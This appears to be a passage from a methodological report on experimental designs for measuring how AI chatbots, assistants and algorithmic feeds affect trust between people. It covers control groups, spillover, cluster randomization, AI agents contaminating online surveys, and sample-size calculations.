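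An experiment can compare a chatbot with many alternatives, including a search engine, a friend and nothing at all. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing games. Giving the comparison group something to do separates the chatbot's effect from the effect of taking part in a study every day. But few people would otherwise spend that time on games chosen by a researcher, so an experiment on whether chatbots displace human company should let the comparison group live as usual.

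### Re-ranking feeds with a browser extension

Researchers have the most control when they build the feed themselves. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to sixth place or lower cut the odds of someone choosing to read it by about 40%, but did not change how misleading it seemed. Because the researchers rotated the posts themselves, they could attribute the difference in choices to position. But a few minutes with screenshots can't show how months of using a real feed affect trust in people.

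A browser extension makes similar changes to live feeds. Sending posts to a server for re-ranking slows the feed, and the delay alone might annoy people, so Stray and colleagues gave the control group in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge the same delay. They phased it in during each person's first two weeks, before changing any rankings.

With this design, researchers can attribute a change in trust to the new ranking, because both groups otherwise use the same platform in the same way. But they can't test parts of the algorithm that the extension doesn't reach. The extension receives only posts that the platform has already selected, so to add hostile posts to people's X feeds, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. The extension also changes one person's feed while that person's friends keep the usual one, which is a reason to randomize whole communities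 instead.

Recruitment is also expensive. Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 on it, or over $100 for each person who answered the last survey.

### Random assignment inside a company

A company can give users different versions of its own system, on phones as well as computers, without asking them to install anything. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how the online retailer Alibaba did this with an AI assistant for customer service staff. Alibaba chose at random which of 5,940 new service agents got the assistant, and together the agents handled about 2.56 million chats in four weeks. It matched customers to agents in the same way as before, so customers did not choose whether their agent had AI help. Researchers running a similar experiment could ask customers afterwards how much they trusted the agent and how much they trust strangers in general.

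Alibaba gave the assistant to every agent the day after the experiment ended. That left no comparison group for measuring slower effects, which matter for trust. A company also decides which versions to test, what to ask and whether to publish the answer. It has obvious reasons to track customer ratings and sales, but few to ask whether customers have become warier of strangers.

### Paying people to give up AI

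Researchers without a partner company can pay people to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites.

The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the one-day break, and participants reported seeing more people in person. Some wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Zhao and colleagues did not measure trust. If the extra contact was mostly with people the participants already knew, it might have raised in-group trust and so lowered R.

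As with social media, giving up AI may not simply reverse the effects of taking it up. The design also excludes anyone who would refuse to stop for $40 a week, perhaps including the people who depend on AI most. Zhao and colleagues argue that such experiments will still become more necessary, because researchers will find it harder to recruit people who don't already use AI.

### Offering AI and letting people decide

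Researchers can also encourage people to use an assistant without requiring it. Jiang and Ye (2026), in *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games*, registered an experiment of this kind that includes a trust game. Everyone first plays without AI. Some then play again with the option of consulting an assistant, while the others play again without one. The second group is there to measure how much decisions change through practice alone. They plan to recruit 500 to 600 people by the end of 2026.

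People who accept such an offer may have trusted others less from the start. Researchers should therefore compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, then adjust for how much the offer changed AI use. The random offer serves as the instrumental variable in this adjustment, as broadband did in Sabatini and Sarracino's work.

Suppose 20% of people use an assistant without the offer and 60% use it with the offer, a rise of 40 percentage points. If trust is 0.8 points lower on average among those who got the offer, the estimated effect of using the assistant is

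−0.8 / 0.40 = −2 points

Out of every 100 people, 20 would use the assistant with or without the offer and 40 would not use it either way, so the offer changes nothing for these 60. The remaining 40 use it only because of the offer, so they must account for the group's whole loss of 80 points, an average of 2 points each.

The calculation is correct only under these assumptions:

- Researchers made the offer at random.
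- The offer affects trust only by changing whether people use the assistant.
- Nobody reacts against the offer by giving up an assistant they would otherwise have used.
- One person's offer does not affect anyone else's trust.

The assumption that the offer affects trust only through use of the AI system is often hard to defend. If a free subscription pleases people and raises trust by 0.1 points among everyone offered it, the observed fall is 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the estimated effect is −1.75 instead of −2. Dividing by 0.40 makes any such error two and a half times as large. It also multiplies the standard error by two and a half, and the multiplier is larger when fewer people take up the offer, so low uptake produces a very imprecise estimate.

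The 2-point loss of trust also applies only to people who changed their behaviour because of the offer. Those who already used AI every day might have lost more trust, or none.

Researchers can make the same adjustment when they pay people to stop using AI, but it is harder when some people comply only partly. Among participants who finished Zhao and colleagues' study, 81% of the 14-day group avoided AI throughout. Dividing the 0.10 SD fall in loneliness by 0.81 gives 0.12 SD, if the break had no effect on the other 19%. But a single message to ChatGPT counted as a violation, so some of that 19% had probably used much less AI than usual and may have benefited too.

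### Launches, outages and bans

If nobody can assign people to an AI system, researchers can compare places where it arrived or disappeared at different times. Suppose a new assistant launches in one region, where average trust then falls from 5.2 to 4.9. In a region that doesn't have it yet, trust falls from 5.0 to 4.9. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(4.9 − 5.2) − (4.9 − 5.0) = −0.2

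Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the launch, trust would have fallen by 0.1 in both regions. That may be wrong, because companies choose where to launch first, and trust may already have been changing faster in places with many likely users. Researchers can look for this problem by checking whether trust in the two regions moved together in earlier years.

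A launch that spreads from place to place can also produce a false null result. Suppose the assistant lowers trust by 0.2 points a year for several years. When it reaches a second region, trust there starts falling at the same rate as in the first. Comparing the two regions would then suggest that the assistant has no effect. Researchers can avoid this by using only places that still lack the assistant as the comparison. Stray and colleagues faced a related problem when software delays forced them to start some rankers a month later than others, just before an election. When they analyzed time spent on the platforms, they allowed for different daily trends among people who had enrolled on different dates.

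Outages are closer to random, but most are probably too short to change anyone's trust. Bans last longer, but some people evade them, and when a government bans a platform during unrest, it is hard to separate the effect of the ban from that of the unrest. All these comparisons also need surveys that were already running in the right places and asking about trust, and many of those will have asked only the standard question.

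### Separating the text from the suspicion

An AI-written message could affect trust because of what it says or because readers suspect that AI wrote it. Researchers can separate these effects with a two-by-two experiment that varies both who wrote the text and who participants think wrote it. The invented scores below show average trust in the sender on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Participants told that a person wrote it | Participants told that AI wrote it |
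|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 70 | 62 |
| AI wrote it | 68 | 58 |

The top row shows the effect of suspicion, because the text is the same and only the stated author changes. A writer whom readers wrongly suspect of using AI loses 8 points. The left column shows the effect of the content. When readers think a person wrote the text, the sender loses 2 points if the wording is AI's.

Openly AI-written text scores 12 points lower than human text (58 versus 70), more than the sum of the other two effects. This is because the AI label lowers the score by 10 points when AI wrote the text but by only 8 when a person did. Readers who expect AI may be quicker to notice its faults.

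Jakesch and colleagues' first Airbnb experiment used only the top row, since hosts had written all the profiles, so it provides no evidence about how AI-written text affects trust. For now, the left-hand column is the better guide to everyday messages, because Zhu and Molnar found that people who were told nothing about AI rated the sender of an email as if a person had written it. Adding a group that is told nothing would show whether this is still true.

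To study the radius of trust, researchers would run the same experiment with messages from friends and from strangers, and check whether suspicion reduces trust in the strangers more than in the friends. A single message is unlikely to change trust in strangers generally, so participants would need to receive messages for several weeks and then answer the full set of trust questions.

Two of the four cells require lying to participants. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) used a similar deception, telling people that an AI was helping them when it wasn't. An ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers told participants the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their data. In a study of trust, the final survey has to come before participants are told the truth, since learning that a researcher lied could make them less trusting. Any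 later follow-up would measure people who know they were deceived.

Researchers could vary suspicion without lying by giving one group of participants a set of texts of which AI wrote 10%, giving another group a set of which AI wrote 90%, and telling each group the true share. If both sets include some of the same human-written texts, differences between the groups' ratings of those texts come from suspicion or from the contrast with the rest of the set.

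### Guesswork, dropout and phones

Participants who guess what researchers expect may change their answers to match. People know when they have given up ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues asked the comparison group to give it up for a day, partly to make the two groups' experiences of the study more similar. Re-ranking a feed is easier to conceal. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74.2% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed changes the researchers had not made.

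Uneven dropout is a more serious problem, because it can undo the randomization. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 85.9% of the 14-day group finished but only 74.3% of the one-day group did. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the others.

One way to judge how much uneven dropout could bias the result is to remove people from the group with the higher completion rate until the two rates match. That means removing about 14% of those who finished the 14-day break, first those with the highest scores and then, in a separate calculation, those with the lowest. If scores follow a bell curve, each version moves the group's average by about 0.25 SD, more than the 0.10 SD effect on loneliness. These are worst cases, and Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the characteristics of people who had dropped out. But a small effect on trust would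 be hard to defend if dropout were this uneven.

Dropout before the treatment starts does not bias the comparison. Of the 17,095 people who installed the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's extension, 9,386 entered the study. Most of the others removed the extension within a week. Nobody's feed changed during their first two weeks, so the new rankings can't have caused those removals.

Phone use weakens the treatment because a browser extension on a computer doesn't change what people see on their phones. If the extension changes a quarter of what people see, and the effect is proportional to that share, a true effect of −0.20 SD will look like −0.05 SD. Stray and colleagues therefore recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, and Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in a web browser. Zhao and colleagues' extension checked each person's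 ChatGPT account for new conversations, which revealed use on any device. It would still have missed someone who switched to another company's chatbot on a phone.

### AI agents in online surveys

Many of these experiments rely on online surveys, which AI can now answer. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) summarizes work by the political scientist Sean Westwood, who built an AI agent that could pass as a human respondent.

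How common such agents are is a separate question. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who get AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate on their own inside a survey company's panel. An agent in a panel would have to maintain a believable identity over many surveys. One author works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

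Estimates from 2026 of how often AI agents answer online surveys vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found signs of agents in at most 1% of responses on every platform except Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the share was 11–16%. Prolific funded that study, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports Westwood's objection that outsiders can't check the company's detection tool. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their materials and found higher rates. On the seven platforms they tested, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one test for AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some who failed may have been people pasting in answers, and the 6% on the best platform was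 not significantly different from the in-person rate.

AI assistance also seems to be rare and concentrated among a few workers. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 survey submissions and found AI assistance in 1% of them. Five percent of workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. Half of the assisted submissions involved closed questions, so measuring trust with rating scales does not prevent AI assistance.

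AI agents that answer the survey for participants mostly dilute the measured effect if they are equally common in both groups. Unequal shares are a greater problem because they can create a false effect. Suppose people average 5 on a trust scale and agents average 7. If agents provide 6% of the answers in the group with an AI assistant and 2% in the comparison group, the assistant will appear to raise trust by 0.08 points even if it has no effect. Experiments on AI are especially prone to this error because giving people an assistant also gives them a tool for filling in the survey, while blocking AI takes that tool away.

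Researchers can reduce the problem by using panels that verify who their members are and track them over time. In the Prolific-funded study, panels that recruit their own members also got better data from human respondents than marketplaces that resell respondents, and this difference was several times larger than the effect of AI. Researchers can also tell respondents clearly whether they may use AI and ask whether they did, as *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends. However, the same paper found that blocking copy and paste lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk.

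Strict screening can itself increase error. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of removing bogus respondents from a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 adults. None was reliable by itself, and matching people to voter records increased error because it removed genuine respondents. In trust research, distrustful people may also refuse to give the name and contact details needed for such a match.

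In-person interviews are the surest way to know that a human is answering. Andrew Gordon of Prolific, lead author of the study Prolific funded, told Retraction Watch that returning to them entirely would be "extremely regressive" because online samples are usually more diverse. A reasonable compromise is to interview a random subset of each group in person and check whether the estimated effect matches the online one. Researchers should not interview one group and send the other a web form, because the European Social Survey's switch to questionnaires showed how much the method alone can change reported trust.

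### Outcomes that should not change

Researchers can detect some of these faults by including outcomes that the AI system could not plausibly affect. A new feed cannot change how many siblings people have or where they went to school. If the treated group reports more siblings at the end, the likely explanations are chance, uneven dropout or unreliable answers. Asking participants for these facts at both the start and the end also helps identify accounts that another person or an AI agent has taken over.

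To detect a change in mood or in how people use a rating scale, researchers need to ask for opinions unrelated to the treatment, such as how comfortable respondents find their mattress, because factual questions cannot detect either change. If a political feed seems to lower trust in foreigners by 0.1 SD and satisfaction with mattresses by the same amount, participants have probably become gloomier or more careless in general. The check is useful only if the study is large enough to detect a 0.1 SD change in both.

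Researchers can also check that trust did not differ between the two groups before the treatment began, and that a region's trust did not fall before the assistant launched there.

### What data the law gives researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now gives outside researchers a right to some of the data that platforms hold. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the services covered in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI services.

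Researchers must pass vetting, and their work must concern "systemic risks" to the EU. Weller's examples of these risks include harm to elections, minorities and fundamental rights, but not a loss of trust between people. Researchers studying the radius of trust would therefore probably have to present their work as research on something like discrimination or political conflict.

The Act does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by taking the word to mean anonymous totals in ready-made datasets. Such totals would be of little use for measuring the radius of trust, because researchers need to link what each person saw to that person's survey answers.

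Researchers' access to platform data also remains incomplete in practice. In July 2026, the European Commission approved X's plan for giving researchers data, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X then had six months, until January 2027, to carry it out.

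The largest platforms must publish risk assessments and outside audits each year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a free library where people can search these reports with an AI assistant. The reports cover how companies assess their own risks and safeguards, but they can't replace data on individual users.

Article 40 does not oblige a platform to run experiments for outsiders. Researchers could still ask for records of which users or regions received a new feature first, and compare earlier and later recipients as they would in any staggered launch. They would have to collect answers to the trust questions themselves, from users who agreed to have them linked to platform data. Users can also hand over their own records without the platform's cooperation, as the workers in Guntuku's study did with their ChatGPT histories.

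## Measuring effects on whole communities and over years

Trust is hard to study with experiments that change one person's feed at a time. A woman whose new feed has fewer hostile posts about migrants still lives among people whose feeds haven't changed. She hears their stories at lunch, and how strangers treat her depends partly on what they have been reading. If the whole town had the new feed, her trust might change much more, or not at all.

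### What short trials of quitting leave out

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares the usual trials with the claim that the mass adoption of social media has harmed teenagers' mental health. The trials differ from mass adoption in what people do, how long they do it, and how many people do it. These differences also matter when measuring effects on trust.

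The claim is about joining social media, but most trials study quitting. Suppose a man comes to believe, from two years of reading his feed, that foreigners are dangerous, and he stops talking to the ones at work. He may not start talking to them again after three weeks without the feed. The experiment on X found an effect from switching the algorithm on but not from switching it off, which suggests that trials of quitting can miss the effects of joining. Trials of joining also need participants who have never used the system, while trials of quitting need current users.

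The claim is also about the effects of years of use. Felton's ideal trial would compare 16-year-olds who had used social media for two years with 16-year-olds who never had. A typical real trial compares people who have used it for two years and three weeks with people who used it for two years and then stopped for three weeks. Over several years, a feed might reduce trust in strangers further as its users turn down chances to meet new people, or the effect might fade as they get used to what they see.

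Felton considers scale perhaps the most important difference. A person who gives up a hostile feed while everyone else keeps it can still pick up distrust from it. Friends may show her its posts or pass on suspicion they learned from it. If her friends now socialize mainly online, she has fewer chances to meet people through them. Newspapers may print more frightening stories because those spread well on social media, and she will read them even without an account.

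Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI and the 23-country experiment by Rathje and colleagues have all three limitations.

### Local and global effects

A local effect is what happens when one person's treatment changes, and a global effect is what happens when everyone's does. Felton defines them with potential outcomes, which are the answers a person would give in different situations. The definitions use these symbols:

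- n is the number of people in the population, and i stands for any one of them.
- zᵢ is 1 if person i has the AI system and 0 if not.
- z₋ᵢ is the list of ones and zeros for everybody else. **1** means that all the others have the system, and **0** means that none of them do.
- Yᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) is the trust that person i would report in that situation.
- Σ means adding up over all n people.

The average effects are then

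local effect = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(1, **0**) − Yᵢ(0, **0**)]

global effect = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(1, **1**) − Yᵢ(0, **0**)]

The invented numbers below are averages of out-group trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Nobody else has the system | Everyone else has the system |
|---|---|---|
| The person does not have it | 50 | 46 |
| The person has it | 49 | 44 |

The local effect is −1 and the global effect is −6. Now suppose that, once everyone has adopted the system, an experimenter pays a few people to quit. The quitters score 46 and the others 44, so the system seems to lower trust by 2 points. The other 4 points of the global effect come from other people's use of the system, which lowers trust equally in both groups and so doesn't show up in the comparison.

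Recruiting participants who don't know each other stops them from affecting one another, but it does not help because the people around them still affect them all. To measure the effect on the radius of trust, researchers would subtract the global effect on in-group trust from the global effect on out-group trust.

### Why small effects might add up

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that individual experiments will usually underestimate social media's effects on a society. If they are right, many of the small and null results in this field are weak evidence that platforms are harmless.

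Part of their argument is that collective outcomes such as polarization arise from how people treat each other, so adding up the effects on isolated individuals can give the wrong total. Spillover makes this worse by blurring the difference between the groups in an experiment. For example, someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that her friends found through the algorithm and shared.

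Effects can also outlast their cause, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call hysteresis. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would still speak the language, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the app had taught them nothing. A two-week trial would also end before much feedback between users and algorithms had occurred. A user who has become slightly warier of strangers may click on more crime stories, and the algorithm may then show more of them.

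Their main example of a collective effect is an experiment on voting. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly assigned Facebook users to see either no message or a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already voted. They then checked public records to see who had voted. The message led about 60,000 of its recipients and about 280,000 of their friends to vote, so the total effect was more than five times the direct one.

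Nearly all of the spillover came through close friends, who made up only 7% of Facebook friendships. If distrust spreads the same way, people could come to distrust strangers mainly through their close friends.

The size of the multiplier is uncertain. Bond and colleagues estimated that close friends raised turnout by 1.8%, but chance alone could easily have produced an estimate as high as 1.2%. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and estimated 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 through friends, for a total three times the direct effect (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). A banner at the top of the page influenced recipients' friends, but messages within the feed had no detectable effect on friends. Unlike trust, voting is a single public act that friends can copy in a day.

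### When spillover weakens an effect

Spillover and feedback can also make a global effect smaller than the local one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that negative feedback can dampen or reverse an effect, but they expect that local estimates more often understate the global effect. Nobody has enough evidence to know whether this holds for AI and trust.

The local effect could be larger if, as the Airbnb experiments suggest, people penalize AI use only when it sets someone apart. It could also be larger if an AI assistant protects its users from fraud and the fraudsters move on to people without it. A trial of individuals would then show that the assistant's users trusted strangers more than non-users did, even if average trust in the town had not changed.

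A simple model shows how much depends on the way friends react. Suppose a feed directly changes each person's trust by a, and that trust also changes by b times the average change among that person's friends. If everyone gets the feed, the total change D must satisfy

D = a + b × D, so D = a / (1 − b)

This works when b is between −1 and 1. If a is −1 point and b is 0.5, trust falls by 2 points. If b is 0.8, it falls by 5. If people respond to their friends' suspicion by defending strangers, so that b is −0.5, it falls by only 0.67. An experiment that changes one person's feed can estimate a but not b.

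Finding no effect on individual users' trust doesn't rule out an effect on the whole community. A feed could make its users ruder to strangers without changing their own trust. A trial of individual users would then find no effect on trust, even if the people they were rude to came to trust strangers less.

A small measured effect on individuals therefore neither proves nor rules out a large social effect. Critics of AI should be cautious too, since they could explain away any null result by appealing to spillover. Anyone who claims that spillover produces a large effect needs to find that effect in the people around the users.

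### What individual trials are still good for

Individual trials can answer questions about one person. Felton and Bak-Coleman and colleagues agree that such a trial can help someone decide whether to quit social media, because that person, like a trial participant, would quit while everyone else kept using it. Individual trials are also the cheapest way to find out which features of a feed or chatbot affect trust at all, before anyone spends money on changing a whole town.

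They can even measure some spillover. Bond and colleagues randomized individuals but knew who was friends with whom, so they could compare the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people who didn't. A small study of AI could do something similar by asking each participant to name two friends before random assignment, and later asking those friends the trust questions.

### Randomizing schools, towns and households

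To estimate a global effect, researchers need to treat whole communities and compare them with untreated ones, a design called cluster randomization. Felton suggests that it could be invaluable for studying widespread access to generative AI. Researchers must assume that communities don't affect each other. They also need enough communities to average out the differences between them, which makes the design much less efficient than randomizing the same number of individuals.

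The IRL Trial in Bradford, England, is applying this design to social media. Researchers plan to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 and launch the full trial in autumn 2026, according to *The IRL trial*, a page from the local health research programme Born in Bradford. They randomize whole school year groups, so a pupil's classmates get the same treatment. Yorkshire & Humber ARC's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford* describes the treatment as six weeks with an app that enforces a daily limit (for example, one hour) and a night-time curfew.

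Using whole year groups won't remove all spillover, because pupils have siblings and friends in other years. The trial is also expensive. Born in Bradford lists a grant of £1.2 million over two years, or about £300 per pupil. The ISRCTN trial registry entry, *The IRL Trial*, lists anxiety as the main outcome. Adding the trust questions would increase the cost of a trial like this only slightly.

*Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026), a report by the Indonesian polling firm SMRC, working with Princeton University, describes an experiment on giving up social media for a month. Researchers randomly assigned 1,502 people in 30 Indonesian cities to quit alone, to quit together with willing adults in their household, or to carry on as usual. Compared with the control group, wellbeing rose by 0.8 points out of 100 among those who quit alone and by 1.6 among those who quit with their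 household.

This is weak evidence that global effects are larger. Only the household group's improvement in overall wellbeing was statistically significant, and SMRC compares each group with the control group rather than comparing the two with each other. The researchers also paid the relatives who took part, and the extra money could itself have improved the mood of these households. According to Felton, only about a third of the other household members quit, which would have weakened any effect. SMRC reports no results on trust.

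Fieldwork is a large part of the cost of such trials. SMRC's interviewers visited 6,206 homes to find their 1,502 participants.

Studying isolated places can reduce spillover between communities. *What's up without WhatsApp?*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a study planned for 2026 of how losing partial access to WhatsApp affects social capital in three remote Indonesian island communities. Three communities are far too few for cluster randomization, so a study of global effects would need many more islands.

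### Varying the share of people treated

Treating everyone in some communities and nobody in others shows the total effect, but not how much of it comes from spillover. To measure spillover separately, researchers can randomly assign each community a share of people to treat, then randomly choose who in that community gets the treatment. Liu and Shaikh (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, developed tests of whether the spillover onto untreated people is zero or exceeds a limit fixed in advance.

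The most important comparison is between untreated people in different communities. If their trust averages 50 in towns where nobody has an AI assistant and 48 in towns where half the residents have one, the assistant has lowered trust by 2 points among people who never used it.

A trial in Honduras shows the scale this can require. *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'* (Krishna and Christakis, 2025) describes how researchers gave health advice in monthly home visits for 22 months, varying the share of households visited from 0% to 100% across 176 villages. They surveyed 24,702 people at the start and mapped who was friends with whom. In the 110 villages the paper analyses, a third of those surveyed at the start had dropped out by the end, nearly half of them because they had moved away. People who move may differ in trust from those who stay, since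 they have to deal with more strangers.

Trials that look for spillover often don't find it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports that giving some patients a chatbot had no effect on other patients of the same doctors. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in Malawi that varied the share of schoolgirls offered cash in each area, and found no statistically significant spillover. With only nine areas for each share, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

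An experiment on X in Nigeria shows that the measured effect can depend on where researchers look for it. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, 2026) tested short videos in which celebrities spoke against ethnic hatred. They divided 73,136 users into 4,253 clusters of people who often mentioned each other, and randomly assigned each cluster to get the videos or not. They then reversed each user's assignment with 18% probability, so about 82% of users in treated clusters and 18% in the others were eligible for the videos.

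Users assigned to the videos shared or wrote 2.5% fewer hateful posts than the control group. Having more treated contacts made no detectable difference, perhaps because participants rarely interacted with each other. Only 3.4% of the accounts they reposted belonged to other participants. But Jahani and colleagues also studied 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts the participants had often shared. Accounts with a larger treated share of their audience lost more of the users who had reposted their hateful posts, including users who were not in the experiment. Treated users also posted less of everything, so the videos may have made them less active rather than less hostile.

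### New users and lasting effects

To study the effects of joining a platform, researchers need to follow people from their first day on it. A company could randomly assign new users to different feeds when they open an account, then survey them for several years. This avoids the effects of earlier use of the same platform, but new users may have spent years on similar ones. Many will also leave before the study ends, and the feeds will change over that time.

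People who have never used social media or AI are becoming rare, and exposing them to a suspected harm would be unethical. Felton therefore suggests encouraging whole schools of non-users to stay off social media while leaving other schools alone. Researchers can also compare communities that have already chosen to wait with those that haven't. *Smartphones and children's mental health* (Veramendi, 2026) does this for a community-led policy to delay children's smartphones, but without random assignment.

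Researchers can test whether an effect outlasts a treatment by continuing to measure it after the treatment ends. Jahani and colleagues found that about 75% of the reduction in hateful posts remained during the four months after the videos stopped.

### Simulations fitted to experiments

When a large enough experiment is impossible, researchers can simulate one. They write rules for how simulated people react to posts and to each other, use data from real experiments to set the strength of those reactions, and then run the model with and without the AI system.

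Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a simulation of community notes, the fact-checks that users attach to misleading posts. Experiments had found that the notes had a large effect on the people who saw them, but the simulation predicted little effect on how many people saw misinformation, because popular accounts spread it before the notes appeared. Later observational research confirmed that the notes were too slow to reduce engagement with misinformation much.

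Simulations cost little to run, but their results are only as good as their rules. In a simulation of trust, the weakest rule would be the one for the influence of friends. Raising this influence, b, from 0.5 to 0.8 in the simple model above more than doubles the predicted loss of trust, and researchers have no good estimate of b. They could get one from an experiment that varies the share of people treated.

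### A possible study of neighbourhood feeds

Neighbourhood apps, where residents post about lost cats, second-hand furniture and suspicious strangers, would suit a study of AI ranking and trust because their users already belong to separate communities. With a company's cooperation, the study could work like this:

1. The company selects towns that are far apart and randomly assigns each one a share of 0%, 50% or 100%. That share of its members gets a chronological feed instead of one ranked by predicted engagement.
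2. Researchers survey a random sample of members, and of residents who don't use the app, before the change and three and 12 months later. They use the recommended set of trust questions.
3. After a year, the company restores the ranked feed everywhere. Researchers repeat the survey six months later to see whether any differences remain.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| All members in 100% towns and in 0% towns | The effect of changing everyone's feed |
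| Members with each feed in 50% towns | The effect of a person's own feed when half the town has changed |
| Members with the ranked feed in 50% towns and in 0% towns | Spillover onto members whose feed did not change |
| Residents without the app in 100% towns and in 0% towns | Spillover beyond the app |
| New members in 100% towns and in 0% towns | The effect of starting with a different feed |

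The comparison of new members is the least reliable because the feed might influence who joins. Researchers could reduce this problem by following people who had signed up before the towns were assigned but had not yet seen a feed.

Changing the feed would cost the company little, so most of the budget would go to surveys, especially of residents without the app. Even the 100% towns would not show the full global effect, because residents would still use other platforms and read national news, and a year may be too short for local institutions to adapt.

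The same design could test an AI assistant built into the app, but residents of the comparison towns could open ChatGPT instead. The study would then measure only what the built-in assistant adds to the AI tools people already use.

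## Deciding how many people to study and what result would count

The number of people a trust experiment needs depends mostly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. The best guide to a realistic effect size is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which Stray and colleagues found a rise in generalized trust of 1.7 points out of 100, or 0.062 SD. These figures imply an SD of about 27 points.

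### Sample size for one measure of trust

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two equal groups, and n people in each group answer the final survey. With trust measured in SDs, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/n). An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But estimates vary by chance, so a true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would produce a significant result only half the time. To raise that chance to 80%, which researchers call 80% power, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) gives

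n = 15.7 / d²

An effect of 0.062 SD therefore requires about 4,080 people per group. Half the effect would require four times as many.

Multiplying by 2.8 is also useful for judging a finished study. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a paper on AI models that grade text, multiplies each standard error by 2.8 to get the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. The trust result in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had a standard error of 0.029 SD, so the smallest effect that experiment could reliably detect was 0.081 SD. If the true effect was 0.062 SD, the experiment had only about a 57% chance of detecting it.

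The published effect may be larger than the true one, which is a reason to plan for a smaller effect. In an experiment as large as the published experiment, an estimate had to reach 0.057 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.03 SD, any significant increase would be at least 1.9 times too large. Planning for 0.04 SD as a precaution would raise the required sample to about 9,800 people per group.

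### Savings from a baseline survey, and losses from dropout

Asking the same trust question before the experiment reduces the number of people needed, because people's first answers account for much of the variation in their final ones. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, including the first in the regression leaves 51% (1 − 0.7²) of the variance in the final answers, so the study needs about 2,080 people per group instead of 4,080. Subtracting the first answer from the second would require about 2,450 per group.

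The reduction in sample size depends on the correlation between the first and second answers, which may be lower than 0.7. Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Americans' Trust in One Another*, asked more than 4,000 Americans a yes-or-no trust question in both 2020 and 2025. Between the two surveys, 14% gained trust and 11% lost it. If about half of the respondents were trusting in 2020, the two answers correlate at about 0.5. At that correlation, regression would reduce the required sample by only a quarter, and subtraction would not reduce it at all. A scale with more answer options and a gap of a few months should give a higher correlation.

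Dropout increases the number of people needed at the start. If only 40% of participants answer the last survey, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers have to enrol about 10,250 people per group to end up with 4,080. With a good baseline measure, they have to enrol about 5,230.

Money alone may not solve this problem. Stray and colleagues recruited through more than a dozen market research firms and believe they nearly exhausted the industry's supply of participants for a few weeks. They also suspect confusion about payment led many people to remove the extension soon after installing it. Next time, they would send monthly emails telling people when to expect the next survey and payment for it.

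### Why the radius needs more people

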